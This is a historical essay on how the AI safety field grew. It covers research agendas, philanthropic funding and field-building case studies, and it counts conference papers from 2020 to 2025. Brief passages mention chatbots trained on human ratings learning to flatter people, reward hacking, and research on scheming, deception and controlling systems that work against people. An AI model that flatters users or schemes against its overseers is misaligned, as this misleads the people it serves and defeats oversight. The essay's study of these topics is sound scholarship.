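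Dafoe first asked whether many powerful abilities will arrive at once, because if they do, studying the order in which they might appear is mostly wasted effort. A sudden leap can happen without a sudden discovery in every area. Suppose the scarcest of three inputs limits progress, so that progress = min(X, Y, Z), where X is good algorithms, Y is computing power and Z is data. If X = 0 while Y = 1 and Z = 1, progress is 0, and buying more computers doesn't help. When somebody finds the missing algorithm and X rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. Dafoe called the previously unused computing power an "overhang". People who looked only at what AI could do would get no warning of the jump.

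A sudden leap in AI capabilities would make a race between countries more dangerous. Safety work probably takes time, so a country that does it carefully may come second, and each country has a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer to go slowly. They could agree to slow down, but only if each could check that the others were keeping the agreement. Dafoe therefore also asked the technical question of how easily an outsider can tell whether a system is safe without seeing all of its owner's secrets.

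### An agenda about extinction

Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) for AI researchers who were already interested in existential safety and wanted technical ideas. They did not try to persuade anyone that extinction was likely. Critch had moved from MIRI to Russell's centre at Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

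In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger published "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", which covers 29 research directions. They chose these for their potential to improve humanity's chances of survival and deliberately drew them from very different parts of AI. A subject could qualify even if many researchers already worked on it, which would have ruled it out for MIRI. It could also qualify if it might do harm, because leaving out every subject with possible bad effects would have produced "a very empty document". The paper discusses the possible side effects of each direction, a habit that medical researchers already had and that Critch and Krueger wanted other computer scientists to adopt.

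Critch and Krueger introduced the word "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way people could not stop. Such a system might lack general intelligence, so watching only for machines that think like people would be a mistake.

They organised their research directions by how many people or institutions delegate tasks, and to how many AI systems. In the simplest case, one person or institution delegates to one system and has to understand, instruct and control it. Most earlier technical work was about this case, which includes familiar subjects such as transparency and learning people's preferences. In the hardest case, many people delegate to many systems.

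The last of the 29 directions, "human-compatible equilibria", concerns this hardest case. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Suppose every company has an AI system that does exactly what its owners ask. Each company gains by handing over a little more of its business to its system, because a company that holds back loses customers. The result could be a world where machines run food and energy production too fast for anyone to follow, let alone stop. People would then have lost control of what keeps them alive, even though every system is aligned with its owner. Researchers would need to find out which equilibria people can survive in and how to reach them. None of the five concrete problems of 2016 covers this, because their example is a cleaning robot that works alone.

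### Leaving extinction out

Critch and Krueger began their preface by saying they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The table shows how much the other agendas discussed it.

| Agenda | How the authors described the worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | A misaligned superintelligence takes resources that people need and "could cause catastrophic damage" |
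| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | A quotation from Stanford's hundred-year study asks whether superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity" |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | "Larger accidents", with a risk that is hard to gauge |
| Dafoe, 2018 | "Human extinction or other permanent loss in value" |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Human extinction, as the subject of the whole document |

The observation is barely correct. Soares and Fallenstein were clearly thinking about the end of humanity but left readers to infer it. Dafoe mentioned extinction explicitly, but his agenda is mostly about politics.

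Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons for the silence. Existential safety affects so many people that no single researcher can easily pursue it. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, which make better examples. And many academics avoided a subject they associated with science fiction.

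Amodei and colleagues focused on practical problems because they thought these were more productive, and that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "Futurist Community" whose work was more philosophical and had little application to modern machine learning. In 2009 the chairs of the AAAI panel had used the word "futurists" for people they wanted to distance themselves from. This looks like boundary work again, though friendly, since Amodei and colleagues cited that community's papers and thanked several of its members.

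Critch and Krueger also wanted precision, but they focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad, while "global catastrophe" can mean many things.

The 2016 agenda's silence about superintelligence probably helped with recruitment. A doctoral student could propose a project on side effects without having to convince a sceptical supervisor that superintelligence was possible. It is impossible to say how much this helped, because the agenda also had authors at famous laboratories, offered problems that people could start on the same week, and benefited from a boom in deep learning.

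The agenda gave readers no way to tell which results mattered for extinction. One experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed was a speech recogniser that detects when its transcription is uncertain, for instance when a speaker has an unfamiliar accent. This research is worthwhile regardless of extinction risk, but a researcher who has never heard of the larger aim has no reason to check whether the method would work on far more powerful systems. Critch and Krueger warned that methods that work now and fail later could create a false sense of security. Leaving the argument about extinction unstated also protected it from criticism, because opponents couldn't easily find its weak step.

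Many later readers connected the 2016 paper to the long-term risks it had left out. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and presents its five problems as part of a field concerned with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical programme. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine and scalable oversight with the problem of supervising a superintelligence. The omission made the agenda easier to sign up to but did not hide its origins for long. A page explaining which results would carry over to much more powerful systems, and why, might have kept most of the omission's benefit and avoided many of its drawbacks.

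### Which problems people took up

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers on eleven topics up to the end of 2019, using three academic databases. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, contributed most to the field's growth. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned it only as a related subject. Reward hacking, safe exploration, distributional shift and "interruptibility" (switching a machine off safely) were still small topics. Work on AI policy was negligible until 2018, the year of Dafoe's agenda, and then grew strongly, though governments' growing interest in AI could by itself explain that growth.

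After three and a half years, the 2016 agenda had not yet produced a large literature under its headings. The counts are rough because Juric and colleagues found papers by their wording and did not read them all. They also point out that much of the thinking about AI safety appears only on blogs and that MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work.

Citations are also a poor guide. The academic search site SciSpace appears to list 70 citations for the version of MIRI's agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2017) published as a book chapter. That would be respectable for a chapter on logic and philosophy, but few AI companies have taken up the agenda's problems.

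The ideas in the 2016 agenda have had far more influence on practice than the early counts suggest. Researchers built the kind of toy worlds it had called for. One of them, in the collection AI Safety Gridworlds, tests whether a program can reach its destination without changing its surroundings irreversibly. More importantly, Christiano and Amodei helped develop a method in which people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that model then supplies most of the reward. AI companies later trained their chatbots this way. The method directly addresses the problem of scalable oversight, but, as the agenda would lead one to expect, it also teaches chatbots to flatter people, because flattery often earns a better rating.

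The list also stayed in use after AI moved beyond the technology it was written for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it to introduce the safety of assistants built on language models, which barely existed in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real incidents. The vocabulary fits many of the incidents but barely covers the organisations that buy, run and supervise the systems, such as a hospital that misuses a product even though its designer specified the right goal.

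Later agendas have widened the list. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed four "unsolved problems": robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety includes threats from a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks that AI makes easier. Safe exploration is no longer a separate category, perhaps because language models learn mainly from text and have few chances to cause physical accidents while exploring.

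*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April of researchers from several countries, including the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was its first author, and Russell and Tegmark helped to plan the meeting. The paper divides research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. Specification, verification and control continue from the 2015 document. Risk assessment was not a main heading in any of the earlier technical agendas, which were written when there were no powerful general-purpose systems to assess.

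The Singapore participants also addressed the race that worried Dafoe. They argued that rival companies and countries can share some kinds of safety research without giving away an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because aircraft makers share what they learn from crashes that everybody can see, and regulators can ground their planes.

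## 2016–2017: what a funder learned from how earlier fields grew

By 2016 researchers had several lists of AI safety problems, but hardly anyone was offering to fund work on them. Elon Musk had shifted his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, and the last grants from his gift were due to end in 2018. Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, knew of no other private donor on that scale. That May he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that his senior colleagues would spend more time on AI risk that year than on any other cause.

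In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute. In September 2016 he published two explanations of how his views had since changed, a blog post titled *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and a much longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

### The missing experts

When Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI, in 2007, he found it fascinating but did not feel qualified to judge it, so he looked at who agreed with it. He assumed that any really important subject would have a community of people with deep knowledge and credentials. Hardly any such people endorsed the Singularity Institute, so he supposed that computer scientists somewhere had a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to state it. His distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at that counterargument.

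In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no definite reason to dismiss AI risk, but were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and many of Bostrom's points were apparently new to people in the field. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the field had no hidden counterargument.

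Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The subject mixes technical and social questions and doesn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science. This helps explain why academics said little about it for so long, and it fits the AAAI panel's thinly argued scepticism in 2009. It removes a reason to doubt the risks, but it isn't evidence that they are real. If, as Karnofsky believed, nobody outside Bostrom's institute and MIRI had thought hard about the subject, then outsiders' weak objections were poor evidence that the insiders were right.

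He had other reasons too. In 2012 he had expected programmers to be able to see how an advanced AI reached its answers, and tools to be easier to build than agents. Deep learning made an AI's reasoning look much harder to follow, and reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about charity in general. He used to think that useful projects nearly always depended on trying something, seeing the result quickly and adjusting. When Open Philanthropy began studying the history of philanthropy, with a scan of 100 claimed successes, he was surprised to find foundations that had come fairly close to achieving a distant goal with little feedback on the way. A donor who believes this will want to know which long-term projects succeeded and why.

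### Paying for people

Karnofsky judged causes by their importance, by how much other people neglected them, and by whether money could make a difference. He considered AI risk important because he thought there was at least a 10% chance that, within twenty years, somebody would develop "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His biggest reservation had long been whether money could make a difference, because the technology might be a century away, and research done in 2016 might then have no bearing on it.

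His answer was that the research could be worth funding even if it proved useless, because it would produce people who understood the problem. In the near term he mainly wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks. This is a sensible aim for a young field, but almost any grant to a clever person could count as achieving it.

Karnofsky also saw several ways to make things worse. Publicity might lead to exaggerated press stories and then to premature regulation, and AI researchers who opposed the regulation might turn against the whole subject. He also worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruists were an "echo chamber". To test this, his staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well and made a special effort to find sceptics. They had held 25 of these conversations by May and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected.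 However, a few well-known researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably understated how much scepticism there was.

Karnofsky's plans included looking for cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until he moved to Open Philanthropy in 2015, took this on. He already knew Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements.

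Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He read or skimmed more than fifty books. His main conclusion is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. For an academic subject, they include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. However, people in the cases he studied used many of the same methods with very different results.

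### Bioethics: the doctors leave a gap

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. New treatments such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, then raised questions that most doctors regarded as a distraction from medicine. Robert Baker, whose history of the subject Muehlhauser quotes at length, blames the American Medical Association, which from 1903 until the 1970s left each doctor to interpret professional standards by his own conscience. The profession therefore had no authoritative view to give legislators and judges when they wanted one.

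Donors paid theologians and philosophers to work on the questions full-time. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute for the subject. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second, at Georgetown University. Within three years, the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funding from the late 1960s to the end of the 1970s totaled $10–20 million.

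The money bought expertise before there was much demand for it. In the 1970s and 1980s, government commissions and courts had to decide hard cases, and bioethicists were the only people who had studied the issues. Demand also grew in medical schools. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and because doctors had written no textbooks, students learned from a book by two bioethicists.

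Baker's best evidence is a comparison with Europe, which had the same new treatments and moral problems. Medical bodies in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained minor figures. This suggests that $10–20 million would have bought much less influence if American doctors had attended to these problems. Muehlhauser says the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much difference they made.

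AI researchers had left a similar gap, and most people who studied long-term risk were outsiders. A funder reading about bioethics in 2017 could reasonably hope that governments would one day need advice on advanced AI and would turn to the people who had prepared to give it.

The comparison with medical ethics, which outsiders could take over from doctors, suits AI governance better than alignment. A court can order a hospital to respect a patient's wishes, and its surgeons need no new science to comply. But a company can't obey an order to make a superintelligent machine safe if nobody knows how, and any method someone discovers will be useless unless the engineers adopt it. Outsiders therefore can't take alignment over from the people who build AI.

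### Law and economics: a tool people could use at once

Law and economics studies how legal rules change people's incentives and costs. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and much of its early success came from an energetic organiser, Henry Manne. Muehlhauser relies on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, perhaps the most impressive of the books he read.

Manne ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later started a similar programme for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. They included Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, neither of whom had yet joined the Supreme Court. The two later disagreed about much on the Court, so attending a seminar did not mean accepting its politics. Manne also raised money for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 students he funded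 this way became academics.

Teles thinks the judges and professors came because the seminars were interesting, and that the network of sympathisers was a by-product. The subject also had plenty of easy problems, because economists had long ago worked out tools that lawyers had hardly used. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

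In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for law and economics programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 money. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley was more than half that amount.

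MIRI's workshops lasted about as long as some of Manne's seminars but attracted few senior academics. Manne taught law professors tools they could use to write an article the week they got home. MIRI asked its guests to invent the tools, and mathematicians left Berkeley with open problems that might have no solution. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues was more like Manne's seminars, since anyone who could train a neural network could start on it immediately.

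The rest of the conservative legal movement began badly. Its first public-interest law firms each covered one region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report on these failures for the Scaife Foundation. Many donors accepted it and, over the next decade, moved their money to long-term intellectual work and to new organisations, such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers.

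Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute was a similar document, but the organisation improved and he eventually funded it. In Teles's account, by contrast, existing groups changed late or never. Karnofsky cited Teles's book in support of one of his new beliefs, that philanthropists do well to give open-ended support to people who deeply share their values. For him, those people were effective altruists. Conservative donors had trusted people they knew and avoided narrow measures of success. But Teles also credits decades of argument inside the movement, which led conservatives to give up several of their favourite legal doctrines. A donor who funds like-minded people without that internal argument may end up with the echo chamber that worried Karnofsky.

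### Two fields that their neighbours shut out

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer save them, in the hope that future doctors can. Companies had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time.

Muehlhauser thinks that advocates of both may have damaged their own prospects in the same way:

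1. They wrote for the public and courted the press before they had done much technical work.
2. They were dismissive of the established scientists next door, who were cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. These were the people they most needed to recruit.
3. The scientists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it was bringing in large sums. They closed ranks.

According to Mike Darwin, a cryonicist and so hardly a neutral source, cryobiologists changed the rules of their society to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. If he is right, this was an unusually blunt case of the boundary work that Gieryn described.

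Other sources on nanotechnology partly support Muehlhauser. MIT Technology Review reports that Drexler and his wife, Chris Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year of his popular book *Engines of Creation*. Its first conference, in 1989, drew about 150 people, and more than half of the talks were on topics such as policy and the theory of computation. A magazine that printed a critique by the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) said nobody had previously challenged the technical claims in public. But Drexler had published a technical paper in 1981, five years before the book. And according to Ed Regis, one of the historians Muehlhauser consulted, the chemist Richard Smalley called himself a fan of Drexler's before becoming his best-known critic, so publicity had not put every chemist off from the start.

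Muehlhauser also misdates the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main American funding programme. He writes that President George W. Bush created it in 2003 and that it sidelined Drexler's ideas in favour of more feasible chemistry and materials science. President Clinton had announced it on 21 January 2000, as Lane recalls in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an article by two of its chief advocates in the White House. Bush signed a later act that authorised it for several years, which is probably the source of the mistake. When the Senate Commerce Committee discussed the bill for that act in May 2003, it was already reviewing the initiative's progress.

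The government had already been funding chemists, physicists and materials scientists for three years when Drexler and Smalley had their bitter public exchange in December 2003. The exchange was therefore probably not the moment when mainstream science rejected Drexler.

Lane also gives reason to doubt that publicity itself was the problem. The initiative's supporters promised a device the size of a sugar cube that could store the Library of Congress, and traced their vision to a famous lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. But they had first held a workshop, in January 1999, that helped produce a detailed research agenda. Thousands of working scientists could see their own subjects in that agenda. Congress provided $422 million for the first year. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 23,015 papers in 2003 with the prefix "nano" in their titles.

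Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that a much broader definition of "nanotechnology" had let specialists attach Feynman's prestige to unrelated research, and that the resulting coalition distrusted the original idea. The same could happen to AI safety if researchers relabelled other work as safety research, which already worried Open Philanthropy. A field can lose its purpose this way even as its budget and publications grow.

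The simplest explanation for both failures is that the ideas don't work. Muehlhauser admits that doubts about feasibility might fully explain them. The New Atlantis reported that many mainstream nanotechnologists considered Drexler's version "bunk", and they may have been right. People inside a rejected field can't easily tell whether critics in neighbouring fields are protecting their own field or correcting a mistake.

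AI risk resembled these two fields more closely than its supporters would have liked. It came from the same circles. The historian McCray (2012), whose book Muehlhauser used, describes how nanotechnology and life extension grew out of a Californian scene of private institutes and rich technology entrepreneurs. Bostrom first gave his paper on existential risks at a Foresight Institute gathering. Advocates of work on AI risk also wrote for the public long before they had a technical agenda, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's manner had put off some AI researchers. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

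Unlike chemists, who had never seen an assembler improve, AI researchers could see their own programs getting better every year. By 2016 the critics also had to contend with Russell and with researchers at Google and OpenAI, who were much harder to dismiss as amateurs. No one yet knew whether a superintelligent machine would behave as Bostrom feared, but it was becoming more plausible that one could be built.

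### Patience, luck and rich friends

Neoliberals favour free trade, privatisation and less regulation. In 1938 the movement consisted of 26 intellectuals who met to discuss a book. The economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded his allies and their donors to spend decades cultivating academics, journalists and think tanks, and to worry less about the next election. They had little influence on government until the 1970s, when high inflation and stagnation discredited the prevailing economic policies. The neoliberals had already worked out an alternative, and within about ten years Britain, the United States and Chile were basing policy on it.

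Muehlhauser thinks that story is roughly right but leaves out too much. Luck played a very large part, since nobody at the 1938 meeting could have brought about the crisis of the 1970s. Neoliberal policies also benefit big businesses and wealthy people, who can afford to promote them. He suspects this was the most important reason for their success. If so, a movement without wealthy backers can't expect similar patience to produce the same results.

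The field of AI risk also benefited from luck, in its case the rise of deep learning. Its support from wealthy backers is more complicated. Preventing extinction benefits everyone, but no company can sell it to customers. AI companies do profit from systems that follow instructions, so they have a reason to pay for part of the work, but they have much less reason to pay for research that might conclude they should slow down.

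Muehlhauser looked at three more fields, which vary in how much large donors contributed to their growth. Donors contributed a great deal to American geriatrics, the medicine of old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012, and its grantees got questions about elderly patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Some projects disappointed, but the effort as a whole worked. AI engineers did not all have to pass a licensing exam, so a funder of AI safety could not use that method.

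The environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mainly on small donations, although foundations provided seed money for many environmental groups. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Neither movement could rely on wealthy beneficiaries, and environmentalists often obstructed wealthy interests. Some of their success was accidental. The main environmental groups did almost nothing to help pass a 1969 law, but a vague phrase in it forced federal agencies to study the environmental effects of big projects and became one of the movement's most effective legal tools.

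In 2017 AI risk had no mass membership and got most of its money from a few very large donors, but like animal advocacy, it relied on books. When a colleague of Muehlhauser's asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal movement what had first influenced them, more than half mentioned Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. No AI primer seems to have had so wide an effect, perhaps because Singer told readers to stop eating meat and *Superintelligence* gave them nothing so simple to do.

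### When a field can survive on its own

Several years later, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, working on a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried a more systematic approach. They studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a particular technology, from fusion power to RNA vaccines. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without depending on a small group of people or funders. For each field, they drew up a timeline and recorded which of 29 factors were present each year.

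Eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. They took between 5 and 63 years, with a median of 18, counting from the year somebody first worked on the technology deliberately. Laboratory-grown meat took the longest. The sample also included AI itself, which according to *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* reached that point in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College brought many of its researchers together for the first time.

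The more of the 29 factors a field had, the more likely it was to establish itself soon. A field with fewer than 13 was unlikely to do so the next year, while one with more than 20 had a good chance. In the two decades before a field was established, researchers usually formed a network, got funding from people who accepted a high risk of failure, published an important paper and built early prototypes. Fields often became established without a prestigious advocate, public enthusiasm or special interest from governments. This suggests that an advocate like Stephen Hawking or a bestselling book may not be necessary, although Snodin points out that such things may still help a great deal.

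There were exceptions. Quantum computing was a small specialty until 1994, when Peter Shor discovered an algorithm with implications for security, and government money soon followed. Fusion research grew quickly after 1951 because a false report of success convinced several countries that they were behind in a race.

The two fields that never became self-sustaining were Drexler's nanotechnology and a programme to reverse the damage of ageing. The table compares them with AI safety as it stood at the end of 2017, as far as the same definitions can be applied to it.

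| Factor | The eight fields that succeeded, when they took hold | The two that had not, in 2020 | AI safety, end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady funding from people who accept failure | All had it | Both had had it for ten years or more | Had it, but from very few donors |
| Early prototypes | All had them | Neither had them | A few methods, tested on small systems |
| Freedom from serious scientific opposition | All had it | Neither had it | Lacked it, with critics such as LeCun and Etzioni |

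By this definition, money alone had not made AI safety self-sustaining by 2017, because the field would have struggled without Open Philanthropy. The field is also hard to judge by its prototypes. A fusion researcher can build a small reactor that produces a little fusion, but a method shown to control a small AI system may fail on a much more capable one, and nobody can try it on a superintelligence beforehand. The definition also leaves out what funders want. If AI companies took over all the funding, the field would be secure, but it might no longer study the risks its founders cared about.

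### How much the histories can prove

Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and Google. The same person decided which factors were present and when the field had established itself, so they could easily, without meaning to, pick a year in which several factors appeared together. Snodin found a suspicious peak in the data that might come from this, and he avoided results that depended heavily on the chosen years. He also warned that the ten fields were not a fair sample, because he and Kinniment happened to know about them, and that the data could not establish causes.

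Muehlhauser examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and said his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be mistaken. He spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He was "very uncertain" whether publicity and rudeness had held back cryonics and nanotechnology.

Neither study has proper controls. Testing whether workshops and fellowships build fields would require comparing the success rates of similar fields with and without them. Muehlhauser chose fields with well-documented histories, and historians seldom write about workshop programmes that failed. The claim that these methods "often work" could therefore mean nine times in ten or one in five. The closest thing to a control is Baker's comparison of American and European bioethics.

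Both studies include the warning about hostile scientists, but their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because they share a case and cover only three rejected fields between them. All three fields promised spectacular technologies and had the same sort of futurist admirers. Snodin thought that he and Kinniment had noticed their two because they moved in those circles. A wider search might have found fields that scientists attacked at first and later accepted.

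Muehlhauser had raised money for work on AI risk as director of MIRI, and in 2017 he worked for a funder that had already made it a priority, so it was convenient for both that the standard methods of field-building turned out to work. His experience could also have biased him in the opposite direction, since the mistakes he found in cryonics and nanotechnology are close to those critics had found in MIRI, and people tend to see their own regrets in other people's history. He did at least report the findings that were unwelcome to his employer, including the doubt that Hayek's strategy would work for a cause without rich beneficiaries.

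It is also hard to show that the study changed what Open Philanthropy did. Muehlhauser announced it in *New Report on Early Field Growth* in April 2017. By then Open Philanthropy had funded a university centre, part of a grant competition and some of MIRI's research, all of which are on his list of obvious methods.

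## 2020–2026: how large the field became, and how separate

In early 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* still described AI safety as "a nascent research community". The field had no conference of its own, although workshops on AI safety had become a regular part of major AI conferences. Most of the field's growth came after that.

### Counting the papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counted AI safety papers at ten leading conferences: four on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. From 2020 to 2025, these conferences accepted 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts.

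Silva and Oduro counted a paper as AI safety if its main subject was "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, a definition they took from AI companies' safety frameworks. They classed papers on making narrower systems reliable separately, such as work on teaching self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians in snow. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, keeping doubtful cases. A second version of the model then checked the papers that had been kept and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 of 3,172.

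The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share grew about thirteenfold, and it is a fairer measure than the count because the conferences themselves nearly tripled in size. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580. In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

The labels are far from perfect. When a model from another company recoded a sample, it agreed with 85% of the decisions about whether a paper's main concern was more than a side note, and much of that agreement could have been chance. One of the two authors then judged 131 disputed labels and agreed with the study on 96. Such errors could shift the totals, but they would have to vary enormously from year to year to produce a thirteenfold rise. The count also omits the large amount of work that researchers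 in this field publish only on blogs and company websites.

### How much of it is about catastrophe

| Main topic of the safety papers | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Agent foundations (the kind of theory MIRI worked on) | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
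| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 |
| Control (limiting the harm from a system that may be working against people) | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| Everything else | 417 |

Silva and Oduro counted 28 papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, or 1.3% of the total. They concluded that the catastrophes the field warns the public about are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

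The 1.3% figure is surely too low as a measure of existential safety research. Scalable oversight and agent foundations come directly from the early agendas, and including them raises the share to about 8%. Counting every paper on interpretability and alignment training as well raises it to about 61%. Nobody can settle on a figure within that range by reading abstracts, because the Future of Life Institute's definition depends partly on whether researchers have a plan for applying their results to existential risk, and abstracts seldom mention one. Many researchers may have such a plan and leave it out, as the 2016 agenda left out extinction, while others may never have thought about it.

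The size of the whole field depends just as much on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examined the simplest definition, that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argued that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under that definition, most of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count would also be safety papers, and the field would be nearly three times as large.

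### People and money

Fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in 2014, by MIRI's estimate. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects other people's estimates, gives a figure of 1,100 full-time AI safety workers for 2025, about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the growth is large under any definition.

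Many more people have written at least one safety paper. In their 2025 study of conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers used the vocabulary of safety but not that of ethics. Roytburg and Miller's idea of safety was broader than Silva and Oduro's. Only 1,233 of the authors they counted had published at least twice, though some of the rest were presumably students at the start of a career.

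The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. In 2025 Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The EA Crux Project reports that 37% of one 2022 training cohort now work full-time in AI safety, though some of them would probably have done so anyway. It estimates that each career change costs between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme.

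Philanthropists gave the field an estimated $110–130 million in 2024. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Transformer disclosed in the same article that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The two totals may not cover the same grants, but they suggest that one funder still provides most of the philanthropic money. Because AI companies pay for their own safety teams, losing Coefficient Giving would no longer end all research, but it would mainly hurt people who are independent of the companies.

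### How the community sustains itself

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, and her colleagues Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang began studying the people behind these numbers. In the study, published in 2024, they describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a seminar notice from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they think four activities hold the community together: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

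Recruits often arrive through the internet. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described the careers site 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are and lists jobs at AI companies and in government. Most of the people she came across had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. They post research on web forums without formal review, and others build on it very quickly because they see the subject as so urgent.

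Much of that urgency comes from forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, and some of these forecasts have spread well beyond the field. Justin Hendrix, who interviewed Ahmed and others for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer went around the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their probability of doom.

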